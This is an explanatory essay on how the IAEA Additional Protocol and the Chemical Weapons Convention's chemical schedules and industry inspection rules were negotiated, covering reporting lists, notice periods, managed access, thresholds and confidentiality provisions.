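Rosenthal and colleagues count the secretariat among those who would have left beryllium out, but also report that it argued strongly for all three materials at the same meeting. The secretariat eventually agreed to drop them. The chairman stated for the record that the materials did not have enough support, and strongly encouraged states to report them voluntarily.

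The protocol's two annexes therefore contain no dual-use items and nothing specific to building the weapon itself. Under these lists, Iraq would have had to declare its centrifuge workshops, but not its work on a device to start the chain reaction in a bomb.

The negotiators left one disagreement unresolved in the text. Australia, Austria, Greece and France feared that a state with no heavy-water reactor could avoid reporting a heavy-water plant by claiming that the product was not for reactor use. They persuaded the committee to delete the words "for nuclear reactor use" from the heavy-water entry. But the entry refers to a definition in the export annex that contains the same words. Australia said it understood the duty to cover heavy water and graphite made for any purpose, and the United States and Britain agreed. Germany replied that not being very explicit about details was sometimes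 helpful when seeking consensus.

### From production figures to "scale of operations"

The agency learns little from a list of factories unless it also knows roughly how much they make. In its first draft, the secretariat asked for each location's production capacity and its present and expected production. By May 1996 it had reduced the request to present annual production and approximate annual capacity.

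In 1992 the United States had opposed any reporting of domestic production, but in January 1997 it explained why it wanted states to report both production capacity and actual production. If a factory can make 10,000 centrifuge rotors a year but reports making 1,000, the agency has a reason to ask whether the rest of the capacity is idle or is supplying a secret enrichment plant.

Companies regard the same numbers as commercial secrets. Brazil said a state should have the right to withhold them. Belgium was willing to report capacity but not output, because firms would be reluctant to release it. Switzerland proposed replacing the whole paragraph with a general profile of a country's nuclear industry. Germany argued that estimates to the nearest order of magnitude would be enough to reveal a suspicious gap. The secretariat pleaded for enough information to compare a state's factories with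 its declared nuclear programme.

The chairman noted that several states wanted more general wording and wrote that each state must give "a description of the scale of operations" at each location. Nobody commented further, and the phrase went into the protocol without the committee ever discussing what it meant. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, delegates agreed only that the data need not be precise. A state that describes its rotor factory as "medium-sized" could probably defend that answer, but it would not help the agency much with the comparison the Americans had in mind.

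### How a suppliers' list became a duty for all

Annex II, the export list, is 42 pages long, far longer than the manufacturing list. The committee accepted it without debating any of its items, because other bodies had already written it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its members to export certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the bomb-usable material involved. The rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing that material, but the treaty does not specify which equipment qualifies. In the early 1970s a group of exporting states, the Zangger Committee, began to write a list. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, suppliers formed a second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its own list in 1978. Developing countries that bought this equipment had little or no part in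 writing either list.

In January 1992 the secretariat proposed that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements report their stocks, domestic production, exports and imports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors would check that imported items had arrived at declared plants and stayed in use there. Japan objected that this went beyond the 1971 agreement and would require significant changes to national laws. Canada and the United States opposed reporting on production. Several governments, including the United States, Russia and China, doubted that physical checks would achieve much for the money, although France would have accepted occasional ones during routine inspections. Blix asked the Board to put off the question of verification, and by May the secretariat had dropped its proposals for reporting production and stocks and for routine checks.

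Reporting imports was also a practical problem, because many countries licensed exports of such equipment but not imports, so their governments had no import records to pass on. The European Community suggested that exporting states inform both the agency and the buyer's government, which could confirm delivery if the agency asked. In January 1993 the secretariat dropped the reporting of equipment imports from its plan.

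The choice of list caused a separate quarrel. When the United States suggested using the suppliers' lists, Mexico objected that this would amount to endorsing the guidelines of a small group of countries with no regard for importers. The secretariat used the lists anyway but was careful not to name the groups that had written them. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries, accepted the scheme in February 1993 on several conditions:

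- Reporting would be voluntary, and the agency would not verify the reports.
- The scheme would not harm industry in developing countries.
- Using the list would not imply approval of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or its work.
- Later changes to the list would count only after the Board had approved them.

The United States wanted the suppliers' changes to the list to take effect automatically unless a government objected within six months. The Board's chairman at first included this in the decision, but the Group of 77 held out until the text required Board approval and said the list was adopted "for reasons of convenience only".

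Four years later the voluntary list became mandatory. The secretariat built the 1993 list into its drafts of the protocol, and in January 1997 Germany urged the committee to accept it unchanged. Austria said the committee only needed to remove the word "voluntary". The secretariat added that more experts had discussed this list than any other, and in greater detail. It did not mention that most of those discussions took place in groups to which the Group of 77 did not belong. At the final session nobody had anything to add, and the chairman took the list as agreed. The Group of 77 did succeed in keeping the Board's control over amendments.

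Delegates argued much more about what states should report for each item. The secretariat had first asked for export licences and, where available, actual exports and imports. China preferred actual shipments, because a company with a licence may never send the goods. Germany, Egypt, Spain and Switzerland wanted to drop the reporting of imports, while Austria thought the importing state should explain where and how it would use each item. The United States proposed that states provide some of this information only on request, which led the committee to a compromise close to the European Community's 1992 idea. The exporting state reports what it sent, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm this only if the agency asks.

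A government with a secret programme will not report its purchases, but under this system the supplier's government may, and the agency can then look for the item in the buyer's declarations. This works only if the supplier's government has a protocol in force and knows what its companies are selling. Items outside the 42 pages, including all the dual-use machinery that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to control in 1992, can be exported without being reported.

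### Private research and national law

Nuclear material is heavily regulated almost everywhere, so a government can usually find out who has it. Research that uses no nuclear material is harder to find out about. An engineer can develop a centrifuge to an advanced stage before any uranium goes into it, and the secretariat wanted to know about such work early. In its first draft, it asked each state to describe all the research it knew of on the nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from mining uranium to handling waste).

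Germany objected in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science, rather than a central authority, planned and paid for much of this work, and that most of them did not have to register it with anyone. The secretariat then narrowed its request. Under the May 1996 draft, states would report government-backed research on most of the fuel cycle, but private research only if it concerned enrichment, waste treatment or reprocessing (extracting plutonium and uranium from used fuel). Japan replied that governments usually could not obtain even this information from companies or guarantee that it was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted the protocol to exclude all research that did not involve nuclear material.

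Germany proposed a broader exemption, which would have made the duty to report subject to the laws in force in each state, and Belgium suggested similar words. The secretariat answered that this would let any state pass a law that neutralised the protocol, and that under international law a state cannot use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. Germany then made a more limited proposal, under which states would have to report research in which the government was involved, but would only have to make "every reasonable effort" to supply information about private research.

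Most delegates who spoke about the change in October 1996, including the Americans, opposed it. The chairman still adopted it in the next draft, and in January nobody objected. Rosenthal and colleagues do not explain why the opposition disappeared, which may have been because of private talks that the official record omits. But they report that the committee accepted Germany's main argument, that ordinary rules such as those on industrial safety did not give governments enough power to demand the information.

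Once Germany had this concession, it argued against broader exemptions. When Algeria asked in January for a reference to national legislation, Germany replied that countries accepting the protocol would mostly have to adapt their laws to it. Egypt wanted the preamble to mention constitutional obligations and the demands of sovereignty. Five states supported Egypt and seventeen, including Germany, spoke against it, so the chairman deleted the passage. The preamble does ask the agency to respect the rights of individuals. Germany first proposed that wording, and Britain and the United States at first opposed it.

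Rosenthal and colleagues, in a review funded by the US Department of Energy, call American leadership essential to the protocol's success. They cite the researcher Oliver Meier, who wrote that Germany had stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. American pressure may well have kept the negotiations going, but it had less effect on what the lists contained. The United States failed to get production figures, a full duty to report private enrichment research, or the wide coverage of dual-use technology that it had once wanted. States with large nuclear industries won most of those arguments because they would have had to collect the information from their own companies.

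A private company that designs reactors or develops new reactor fuel without government involvement or nuclear material does not appear in a state's declaration. If the company works on enrichment, its government must make every reasonable effort to report it. Mexico warned that this wording was imprecise and might create loopholes. Britain and the chairman insisted that it meant a very serious effort, but the committee did not define what a government must do when a company refuses to answer.

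## What may nuclear inspectors see and do on a visit?

The IAEA may make visits, known as complementary access, to check the longer declarations that the Additional Protocol requires. The drafters avoided the word "inspection", partly because the older rules on inspections still apply alongside the protocol. On a routine inspection, inspectors see the strategic points and the records. Under the protocol, they can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site and, in some circumstances, to visit any place in the country.

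### One visit, from notice to report

Suppose inspectors are at a research reactor for a routine inspection. The state has declared another building on the site as a disused workshop, but satellite photographs show new ventilation ducts on its roof, and the agency has asked the state about them. The inspectors give their hosts a written notice, which must include the reason for the visit and what they intend to do. Two hours later they go in. They may look around, wipe surfaces to collect dust, take radiation readings and attach seals. The protocol lists what inspectors may do at each kind of place, and for a building like this they may not read the owner's files.

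The agency then has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did. Because it had raised a question about the ducts, it must also report the result within 30 days of establishing it. Once a year it sends the state its overall conclusions. The secretariat's drafts had no article on such reports. Japan and the United States proposed one, and the chairman put the 60-day and 30-day deadlines into later versions. Argentina also asked for the analysis behind the conclusions, but the final text doesn't require the agency to provide it.

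The agency could have asked to see the workshop even without the ducts, because it needs no specific suspicion to request access on a nuclear site, though it often needs one elsewhere.

| Place | Ground for a visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | Selective checks for undeclared material or activities | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, attach seals |
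| Other declared places with nuclear material or ore, such as mines | Selective checks for undeclared material or activities | Look, take samples, measure radiation, count items, read records about the material |
| Decommissioned plants | Confirming that they are out of use | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, attach seals |
| Declared factories, and research without nuclear material | A question or inconsistency | Look, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records |
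| Any other place the agency names | A question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then look and measure radiation if the samples don't settle the matter |

### When may the agency ask?

In its drafts, the secretariat specified where inspectors could go but said very little about what would justify a visit. Brazil, Egypt, Japan, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted to allow visits only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. This would have seriously restricted inspectors, because a false declaration can be consistent, and the Iraqi scientists at Al Tuwaitha had worked in buildings next to inspected ones. Australia, Sweden and others opposed the limit. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites, but added that the agency would be "fighting the last war" if it could not deal with undeclared sites too.

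The chairman of Committee 24 settled this by treating places with nuclear material differently from places without it. Rosenthal and colleagues think delegates accepted the distinction partly because governments already regulated the places with nuclear material, while most of the other places were private. Brazil wanted to require a "significant" inconsistency before a visit, but the committee refused because a state could then have delayed the visit by disputing whether the inconsistency was significant.

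The protocol also forbids the agency to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Nobody defined either word, and some delegates could not see the difference between them. The phrase came from governments that thought the secretariat had verified nuclear accounts too rigidly and did not want the same routine in their factories. Germany suggested choosing places to visit by random sampling, but the United States objected that this was the opposite of selective. In practice the secretariat chooses the places, and the Board can restrain it through the budget or by instructing the Director General.

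South Korea proposed that, in places without nuclear material, only questions arising from the state's own declaration and earlier visits could justify a request for environmental samples. The secretariat objected that this would rule out published information, and no other government supported South Korea. Opinion had changed a great deal since 1970 and 1971, when the committee drafting the model agreement dismissed a proposal to let the agency use information from all sources.

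A government might also have no legal power to let foreigners into a private laboratory. Australia argued that a state can't sign a treaty and then cite its domestic circumstances as a reason not to comply. Spain accepted that international law came first, but said that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. Under the committee's compromise, a state that can't provide access to a place without nuclear material must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency by other means. Germany wanted to mention constitutional limits for nuclear sites as well. Four states supported the proposal and seventeen opposed it, so the duty to open those sites has no such exception. The agency also keeps its right under the 1971 agreement to seek a special inspection.

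### How much warning should a state get?

The secretariat first proposed 24 hours' notice for most visits and none for a building on a site where inspectors were already working. It asked delegates to imagine an inspector in a control room who wants to know what is behind a door. It argued that making the inspector wait a day would be unreasonable, although an adjacent building not in daily use might need some notice.

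Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany at first wanted at least 24 hours' notice everywhere. Algeria then asked for 36 hours and Egypt and Syria for 48, and in January 1997 Syria and Saudi Arabia said that 48 or even 72 might be necessary. Some of these requests had a practical basis, because the officials escorting inspectors might not have the keys to a building with no nuclear material in it. But a long notice period on a site would have weakened the existing rules, because the 1971 agreement already allowed some routine inspections without warning, and in practice the agency gave two hours' notice of them.

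Germany changed its position in January and proposed the outline of the final rule. Under that rule, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a site to inspect it or check a plant's design, the agency can reduce the notice for any place on that site to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Japan understood "exceptional" to mean something like "hot pursuit". The secretariat found that too dramatic and wanted to cover cases where an inspector sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation. The text does not define "exceptional", and the agency alone decides which circumstances qualify.

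The secretariat supported its case with field trials. Inspectors who asked to see another place on a site after they had arrived got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The agency did not yet have a legal right to this kind of access, so the hosts had presumably agreed to cooperate. The trials therefore show that two hours is enough for a willing host, which answers the objection about keys and escorts, but they don't show how quickly a state with something to hide would let inspectors in.

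Short notice also matters less if it covers only a few places. In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* described a planned safeguards text with the same notice periods of two and 24 hours. But the text applies them only to "covered" sites, and Saudi Arabia has not signed an Additional Protocol. Inspectors could quickly reach a building on a declared site, but the text would not give them access to a workshop across town.

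### What the host may hide

Under Article 7 of the protocol, a state can ask for managed access, under which it might, for example, cover a control panel or keep a site map from leaving the premises. The secretariat's first draft had no article on managed access because the 1971 agreement already protected sensitive process steps. The secretariat added one in the second draft because inspectors would be visiting many more kinds of places.

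That draft gave three grounds for managed access, namely safety, proprietary information and commercially sensitive information. Governments soon proposed more:

- Belgium wanted to include physical protection, meaning the guards, locks and alarms that keep thieves out.
- Germany wanted to cover information that could help others build weapons. Its example was the centrifuge, whose design it had kept secret under an agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands since the late 1950s.
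- Australia proposed national security.
- Germany also proposed classified information, and Mexico suggested "confidential or restricted" information.

The Netherlands objected to "classified" because a state could apply that label to whatever it liked. The United States warned against a rule that would subject everything to managed access. It cited its arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union as evidence that both sides could protect real secrets and still get the assurance they needed. "National security" lasted longer, appearing in square brackets in the chairman's October draft. In January Australia, which had suggested the phrase, said it was open to various interpretations and proposed referring to physical protection and weapons-related information instead. Germany agreed because these covered its main concerns.

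The final text therefore allows managed access to prevent the spread of proliferation-sensitive information, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, and to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. Each ground describes a particular harm that disclosure could cause, so inspectors can at least ask how their visit would cause it, which they could not do if a state could limit access simply by declaring something classified.

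A state can still interpret these grounds broadly, because it decides which information is commercially sensitive. But managed access must not stop the agency from doing what it judges necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains nothing undeclared.

This division of authority works well when inspectors have more than one way to answer their question. Suppose a fuel manufacturer covers a machine, saying its design is a trade secret, and the inspectors want to know whether the machine has handled undeclared uranium. They may be able to find out without seeing the design, by taking wipe samples from the floor around the machine and measuring radiation. The state can then protect the secret without limiting the agency's right to insist on an answer.

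If the inspectors decide that they must see the machine itself, the two rights conflict. Article 7 then favours the agency, since it makes no exception for very valuable secrets, but inspectors can't remove the cover themselves if the state refuses. They can report that the question is still open, and the agency has some leverage because it can withhold its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. At the end of 2007, 82 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol, and the secretariat had reached the broader conclusion for only 47 of them. For the other 35, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because its evaluations were still going on. If the state doesn't mind going without the broader conclusion, the matter passes to the Board.

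The text also protects the agency's position less securely than the state's. Greece wanted it to refer to activities that the agency "deems necessary". The chairman said this was superfluous because everyone understood that the agency would decide, and the words were left out. A government that wanted to dispute the agency's judgment could point out that Article 7 doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. The article also doesn't explain how the two sides should agree on arrangements with only two hours' notice. The secretariat had hoped that states would identify sensitive places in their declarations, and it reported that this had worked easily in the field trials. South Africa thought it impractical to keep such a list up to date, and the protocol makes the list optional.

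### Who approves a new technique?

A treaty that listed every permitted instrument would soon be out of date as inspection technology improved. The 1971 agreement let inspectors use "other objective methods" that had proved technically feasible, and the secretariat wanted a similar phrase in the protocol. Many governments were uneasy about unfamiliar equipment in places inspectors had never visited. Algeria, Argentina, Belgium, Egypt, Slovakia and Spain proposed requiring the concerned state's agreement to each new technique, which would have given every state a veto on its own territory. Slovakia mentioned risks to health and property, and Brazil and Syria said that national law might forbid some devices.

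Germany proposed that the Board of Governors approve new techniques instead, and considered it unacceptable for inspectors to use a method in some countries but not others. The United States opposed both ideas and pointed out that the Board had approved new technology only twice under the 1971 agreement. New Zealand feared delays. Belgium worried that the Board might make a decision affecting it while it was not a member.

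The committee adopted the German proposal for declared places and added a duty to consult the state, which satisfied Belgium. The state can give its views but has no veto. Germany also explained that "agreed by the Board" meant reviewed without objection, so the Board does not need to take a formal decision.

The committee adopted a different rule, also proposed by Germany, for places that the state hasn't declared. Inspectors begin with environmental samples. If the samples don't settle the question, they may look around and measure radiation, but they need the state's consent for anything else. So in the places where the agency has most reason to be suspicious, the state still has the veto that most delegates had refused. Without it, states might not have let inspectors into such places at all, because the protocol lets the agency name any location in the country, including private property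 with no known connection to nuclear work.

### Dust, rivers and borders

Delegates discussed environmental sampling more than any other new technique. Uranium and plutonium leave tiny traces on surfaces and in soil, water and plants, and a laboratory can often tell from them what kind of work was done nearby. The agency could already take such samples at places open to routine inspection, and the protocol let it take them at the other places in the table too. Across all its safeguards work in 2025, the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

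Brazil wanted each state to have a representative present while the agency analysed samples from that state's territory. The secretariat doubted that this was feasible, and Brazil did not pursue it. Algeria proposed taking three samples, one for the agency, one for the state and one in reserve in case of contamination or a dispute. The secretariat replied that inspectors already did this. The state can therefore run its own tests, which gives it some protection against a laboratory error.

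Wide-area sampling was more controversial. Inspectors would collect samples at many points across a region to look for a plant whose location they didn't know. China said the method was still unproven and raised security and cost problems. European governments doubted its value where borders are close together and rivers cross them, because a trace in the water may come from a plant in a neighbouring country.

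Germany again suggested a compromise. The protocol includes wide-area sampling, but the agency may use it only after the Board has approved the method and the procedures and the agency has consulted the state. Belgium questioned whether a binding text should contain a power whose implications nobody yet knew. The secretariat answered that including it now would avoid amending the protocol later. In October 2024, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* still described the method as needing the Board's approval.

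### Keeping what inspectors learn secret

Managed access limits what inspectors see, but they still leave with a lot of information. The 1971 agreement required the agency, in a single sentence, to take every precaution to protect secrets, and the secretariat's first two drafts of the protocol added nothing to this. Japan pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had a whole annex on confidentiality and asked for something comparable.

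Governments were especially worried that inspectors would reveal confidential information after leaving the agency. Brazil noted that former inspectors would be hard to prosecute. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by agency staff as a breach of its own secrecy laws. Spain wanted the text to spell out the agency's responsibility for a leak, and South Korea suggested an independent commission to monitor the rules. The committee adopted none of these proposals. Article 15 instead requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" with rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The secretariat writes the rules, and the Board approves and periodically reviews them.

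The secretariat had argued that security measures need constant updating and that a treaty would freeze them. The argument is reasonable, but as a result the protocol itself sets no penalty for a leak and provides no compensation for the injured company. States must trust the agency and its Board, as they already had to under the 1971 agreement. Rosenthal and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the agency had broken its duty of confidentiality.

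### The nuclear powers' own protocols

The committee asked the recognised nuclear powers to accept some of the same measures but let each choose which. Australia wanted them to consult the agency before choosing. China and Russia objected, and the chairman removed the wording on consultation. The five governments announced their choices when the Board approved the model protocol in May 1997.

| State | Main limit on its protocol | Can inspectors visit? |
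|---|---|---|
| United States | Excludes activities of direct national security significance | Yes |
| Britain and France | Cover only activities linked to states without nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Russia and China | Cover only information about nuclear trade and cooperation with states without nuclear weapons | No |

President Clinton promised to accept the whole protocol except where it involved information or locations of "direct national security significance to the United States". In the committee, delegates had refused to let other states cite national security even to cover up a machine. The American exclusion is much stronger, because it removes the place or information from the protocol altogether. The United States also decides for itself when and where to use managed access.

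This makes some sense because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows these five states to have nuclear weapons, so a secret weapons laboratory in one of them would not violate it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the American protocol is meant to help the agency develop better techniques for use elsewhere, and the British and French ones help it detect undeclared work in states without nuclear weapons. But the arrangement doesn't remove the commercial disadvantage that West Germany and Japan complained of in 1970. India, which is outside the treaty, has a protocol that covers only its nuclear-related exports and allows no complementary access.

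The Center counted 143 states with a protocol in force in October 2024, including India and the five nuclear powers. The IAEA has since reported that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines joined them, bringing the total to 144 by the end of June 2025. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has not brought it into force, and stopped applying it in 2021. At the end of 2024, another 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

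Several of the governments that bargained hardest to limit these visits never accepted them. Egypt and Syria asked for 48 hours' notice, and Brazil and Argentina wanted visits only when there was an inconsistency or a question. In October 2024 the Center listed all four among the states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate a protocol.

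## Who drew up the chemical lists and the rules for industry inspections?

When Japan asked for stronger secrecy rules in the Additional Protocol, it cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had finished negotiating in 1992. Its negotiators had to cover a much larger industry. Few companies handle plutonium, but thousands of ordinary factories could make a chemical weapon or one of its ingredients, and many of those ingredients also go into pesticides, plastics and dyes. No inspectorate could watch all these factories, so the negotiators ranked chemicals by the danger they pose and made a factory's obligations depend on what it makes and how much.

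### Three lists and a catch-all

A scheduled chemical is one named in the convention's three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and a few of their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, governments consider whether a chemical has a history as a weapon or poses a high risk for another reason, such as a structure close to that of a listed agent. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) gives the final criterion for Schedule 1, which is that the chemical has little or no use for permitted purposes.

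Schedule 2 covers chemicals, many of them precursors, that pose a "significant risk" but have some civilian use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or pose some lesser risk, and that industry may make in bulk. The wording on toxicity gets weaker with each list. A Schedule 1 chemical has properties that "would" enable its use as a weapon, but the word is "could" in Acts Online's *Guidelines for Schedule 2* and "might" in its *Guidelines for Schedule 3*, both reprints of the treaty text. Governments only have to take these criteria into account, so they don't place chemicals on the lists by formula.

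Commercial volume weighs heavily in deciding which list a chemical goes on. Armies used phosgene in the First World War, yet it is in Schedule 3 because factories make so much of it. In *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations published by the United Nations disarmament institute UNIDIR, Bernauer (1990) explains that even an important precursor might have to go on the third list if production was enormous, because stricter monitoring would strain the inspectorate and interfere too much with trade.

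The treaty also covers plants that make unscheduled "discrete organic chemicals", a class that includes almost any identifiable carbon compound. These products are mostly harmless, but some of the plants could switch to making weapons. The reporting threshold is lower for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

The treaty's Verification Annex sets the thresholds, which apply to a year's activity. In the table, amiton is an old pesticide related to nerve agents, and BZ is an incapacitating drug.

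| Class | Declare above | Open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (sarin, mustard gas) | 100 grams, or any amount for work on defence against chemical weapons | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals (amiton) | 100 kilograms; 1 kilogram for BZ | 1 tonne; 10 kilograms for BZ |
| Schedule 2, precursors (thiodiglycol) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (phosgene, hydrogen cyanide) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
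| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

### One factory under the rules

If a factory makes 8 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used in some inks and one chemical step away from mustard gas, its government must declare the plant to the OPCW, but that amount is not enough to entitle inspectors to visit. If the factory also buys 500 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, its government doesn't have to declare this, because the Schedule 3 thresholds count only what a plant produces, while the Schedule 2 thresholds also count what it processes or consumes.

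The next year the factory makes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, which puts it above the inspection threshold. It stays open to inspection for three more years even if output falls back to 8 tonnes. If it also makes 900 tonnes of unlisted dyes, inspectors could already have come because of the dyes, but for a much shorter visit. A Schedule 2 inspection can last 96 hours and requires at least 48 hours' notice. At a plant that makes Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, inspectors normally get 24 hours on site and must give five days' notice.

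A visit begins with a written notification, which gives the purpose of the inspection, the inspectors' names and the approved equipment they are bringing, according to India's national authority for the convention, NACWC. The company then briefs the inspectors and gives them a tour, which NACWC says should take no more than three hours in total. The inspectors then compare the factory's records with its declaration, check that no thiodiglycol has gone missing, and look for signs of any Schedule 1 chemical. In Britain, the energy department DESNZ arranges these visits and aims to show compliance while disrupting the company's work as little as possible.

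### How the lists took shape in Geneva

States negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that then had about 40 members. Delegates had worked on a shared draft since 1984, but until 1987 they could not agree to let foreigners inspect chemical plants at all. Western governments had long demanded these inspections. The Soviet Union and its allies had accepted inspectors at sites where states destroyed their weapons, but opposed inspections of industry.

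The ranking by risk owed most to Sweden, which in 1985 proposed three groups of chemicals, each with its own rules. Delegates built this approach into the draft the following year. At the end of 1989, Bernauer reported that they had agreed on the outline of three schedules but were still arguing about several entries, most thresholds, and whether inspectors should visit Schedule 3 plants.

For Schedule 1, the Soviet bloc wanted to limit each country to a single small production facility and a tonne of agent. The United States objected that this would interfere with medicine and research, since some agents, such as nitrogen mustard, are also cancer drugs. Soviet negotiators first gave way on nitrogen mustard, then accepted in bilateral talks that other facilities could make up to 10 kilograms a year. The United States also wanted to exempt laboratories that make less than 100 grams from international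 checks. The final treaty does this, except for laboratories working on defence against chemical weapons.

Delegates had no agreed way to calculate the thresholds for Schedule 2. American negotiators based theirs on military significance, arguing that a few grams made in a small laboratory could not threaten a country's security. They proposed declarations above 1 tonne a year and inspections above 10 tonnes. East Germany replied that a militarily significant quantity depends on the operation and the theatre of war, and that several small plants could each stay below the limit. It wanted a separate threshold for each precursor, based on how much of it would make one tonne of a warfare agent.

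The final figures for Schedule 2 precursors and the 30-tonne declaration threshold for Schedule 3 are the American ones. France had suggested that each superpower would need about 4,000 tonnes of agent for three days of sustained chemical warfare, and other countries about 1,000. A limit of 1 or 10 tonnes is tiny by comparison, and seems to be based more on how many plants governments were willing to open to inspection than on military significance. Bernauer expected as much, writing that practical experience would matter more than formulas.

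The dispute that most affected later inspections was over a fourth list. In 1985 delegates began discussing a schedule of extremely poisonous chemicals that nobody was yet using as weapons but someone might in future. The schedule would also have identified factories that had the safety equipment to handle such poisons and could perhaps switch quickly to making nerve agents. The Soviet bloc supported it to the end.

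Western companies opposed the fourth list because some of its chemicals appear in pharmaceutical research, where an inspector could learn the most valuable secrets. Western governments added that nobody could draw up a complete list, since there might be thousands of such compounds, many with unknown toxicity. Britain gave the example of perfluoroisobutene, a poisonous gas that industry produces in large amounts as an unwanted by-product. Italy argued that to serve as a weapon, a toxic chemical must also be cheap and fairly easy to produce from available materials.

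In 1989 delegates dropped the fourth list, a broad list of possible future agents, and addressed the problem in a new part of Schedule 2. The new part contained one chemical, amiton, which the United States had proposed. Some delegations also suggested the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. In the final treaty the two toxins are in Schedule 1, and amiton is in Schedule 2 with perfluoroisobutene, Britain's example of a chemical that was hard to regulate. Governments with large industries had narrowed the disclosure list, as they did in the Additional Protocol talks several years later.

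### From random checks to the organic class

Without the fourth list, inspectors needed another way to reach plants that could make weapons but didn't handle scheduled chemicals. West Germany had proposed one in 1988. Each country would register its larger chemical plants, and the secretariat would choose some at random for visits of a few hours, long enough to check that they weren't making undeclared scheduled chemicals. West Germany tested the idea in June 1989 and reported that it worked. Critics thought random selection would waste many visits on irrelevant plants, and Britain suggested letting member states choose the sites instead, within a quota.

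Other governments distrusted both versions. Pakistan said in August 1990 that such checks would give the secretariat the right to launch "disguised challenge inspections" against member states, according to the news chronology printed with Cooper's *Inspections on Request* (1990). (A challenge inspection is a visit to any place in one member state at the request of another that suspects a breach.)

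The treaty's class for unscheduled organic chemicals resembles the West German plan. States report the plants, and the secretariat chooses which to inspect partly at random. Governments accepted this cautiously. According to American rules reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, these inspections were to start later than the others, and only if the member states did not decide otherwise. The class partly makes up for the loss of the fourth list, because inspectors can visit a plant without anyone first having to name a dangerous chemical.

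### What chemical companies asked for

Companies joined the discussion late, when a treaty suddenly looked likely. In October 1987 the American Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 percent of US chemical manufacturing, announced its support for the convention. It also urged the US government to protect trade secrets, opposed any expansion of the planned checks on industry and said that no routine system could be foolproof. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. From 1987 on, their representatives met negotiators regularly in Geneva and advised them on inspection procedures, data reporting and secrecy. Bernauer notes that governments had reason to listen because early agreement with industry could prevent opposition when parliaments considered the treaty.

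The best-known meeting took place in Canberra in September 1989, with 66 states and many company representatives. The United States and Australia had planned it as a conference on trade in weapons ingredients. Developing countries suspected an attempt to promote export controls in place of a treaty, so the organisers changed the theme to supporting the treaty negotiations. At Canberra the world's chemical industry collectively backed a global ban on chemical weapons for the first time, and asked for a treaty that protected free trade in chemicals. The American association also announced a voluntary programme for 175 firms to report suspicious orders to their government.

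Companies had more influence on the detail through national trial inspections, in which governments tested the draft rules at their own plants. At least 18 countries reported results to the conference in 1988 and 1989. The trials showed that inspectors could have trouble deciding where a "facility" begins and ends, especially at a site that uses the same equipment for many products. They also suggested that a good records audit might reduce the need for samples, which appealed to companies worried about what a sample could reveal. Canada later held a trial at a Merck Frosst drug plant in Quebec, partly to examine the effect on confidential business information. Like the IAEA's later field trials, these trials relied on willing hosts and couldn't show whether a visit would expose cheating.

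The negotiations over secrecy mainly produced the treaty's Confidentiality Annex. France supplied much of its early text in 1989. Some delegations, including Sweden's, thought others were exaggerating the problem and inspectors could protect most secrets by asking only for what they needed. But the Western companies had unexpected allies in Argentina, Brazil and India, which were building up their own chemical industries. The Soviet bloc also supported them, because it saw that the same wording could protect state secrets.

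Under the annex, information is confidential if the state that supplies it says so, and the OPCW's Director-General is responsible for protecting it. Staff see only what they need for their work. During a visit, the host can point out equipment, papers or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and inspectors must work in the least intrusive way that lets them do their job. A special commission can settle disputes between a state and the OPCW over leaks. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a secret this way cannot claim compensation from it.

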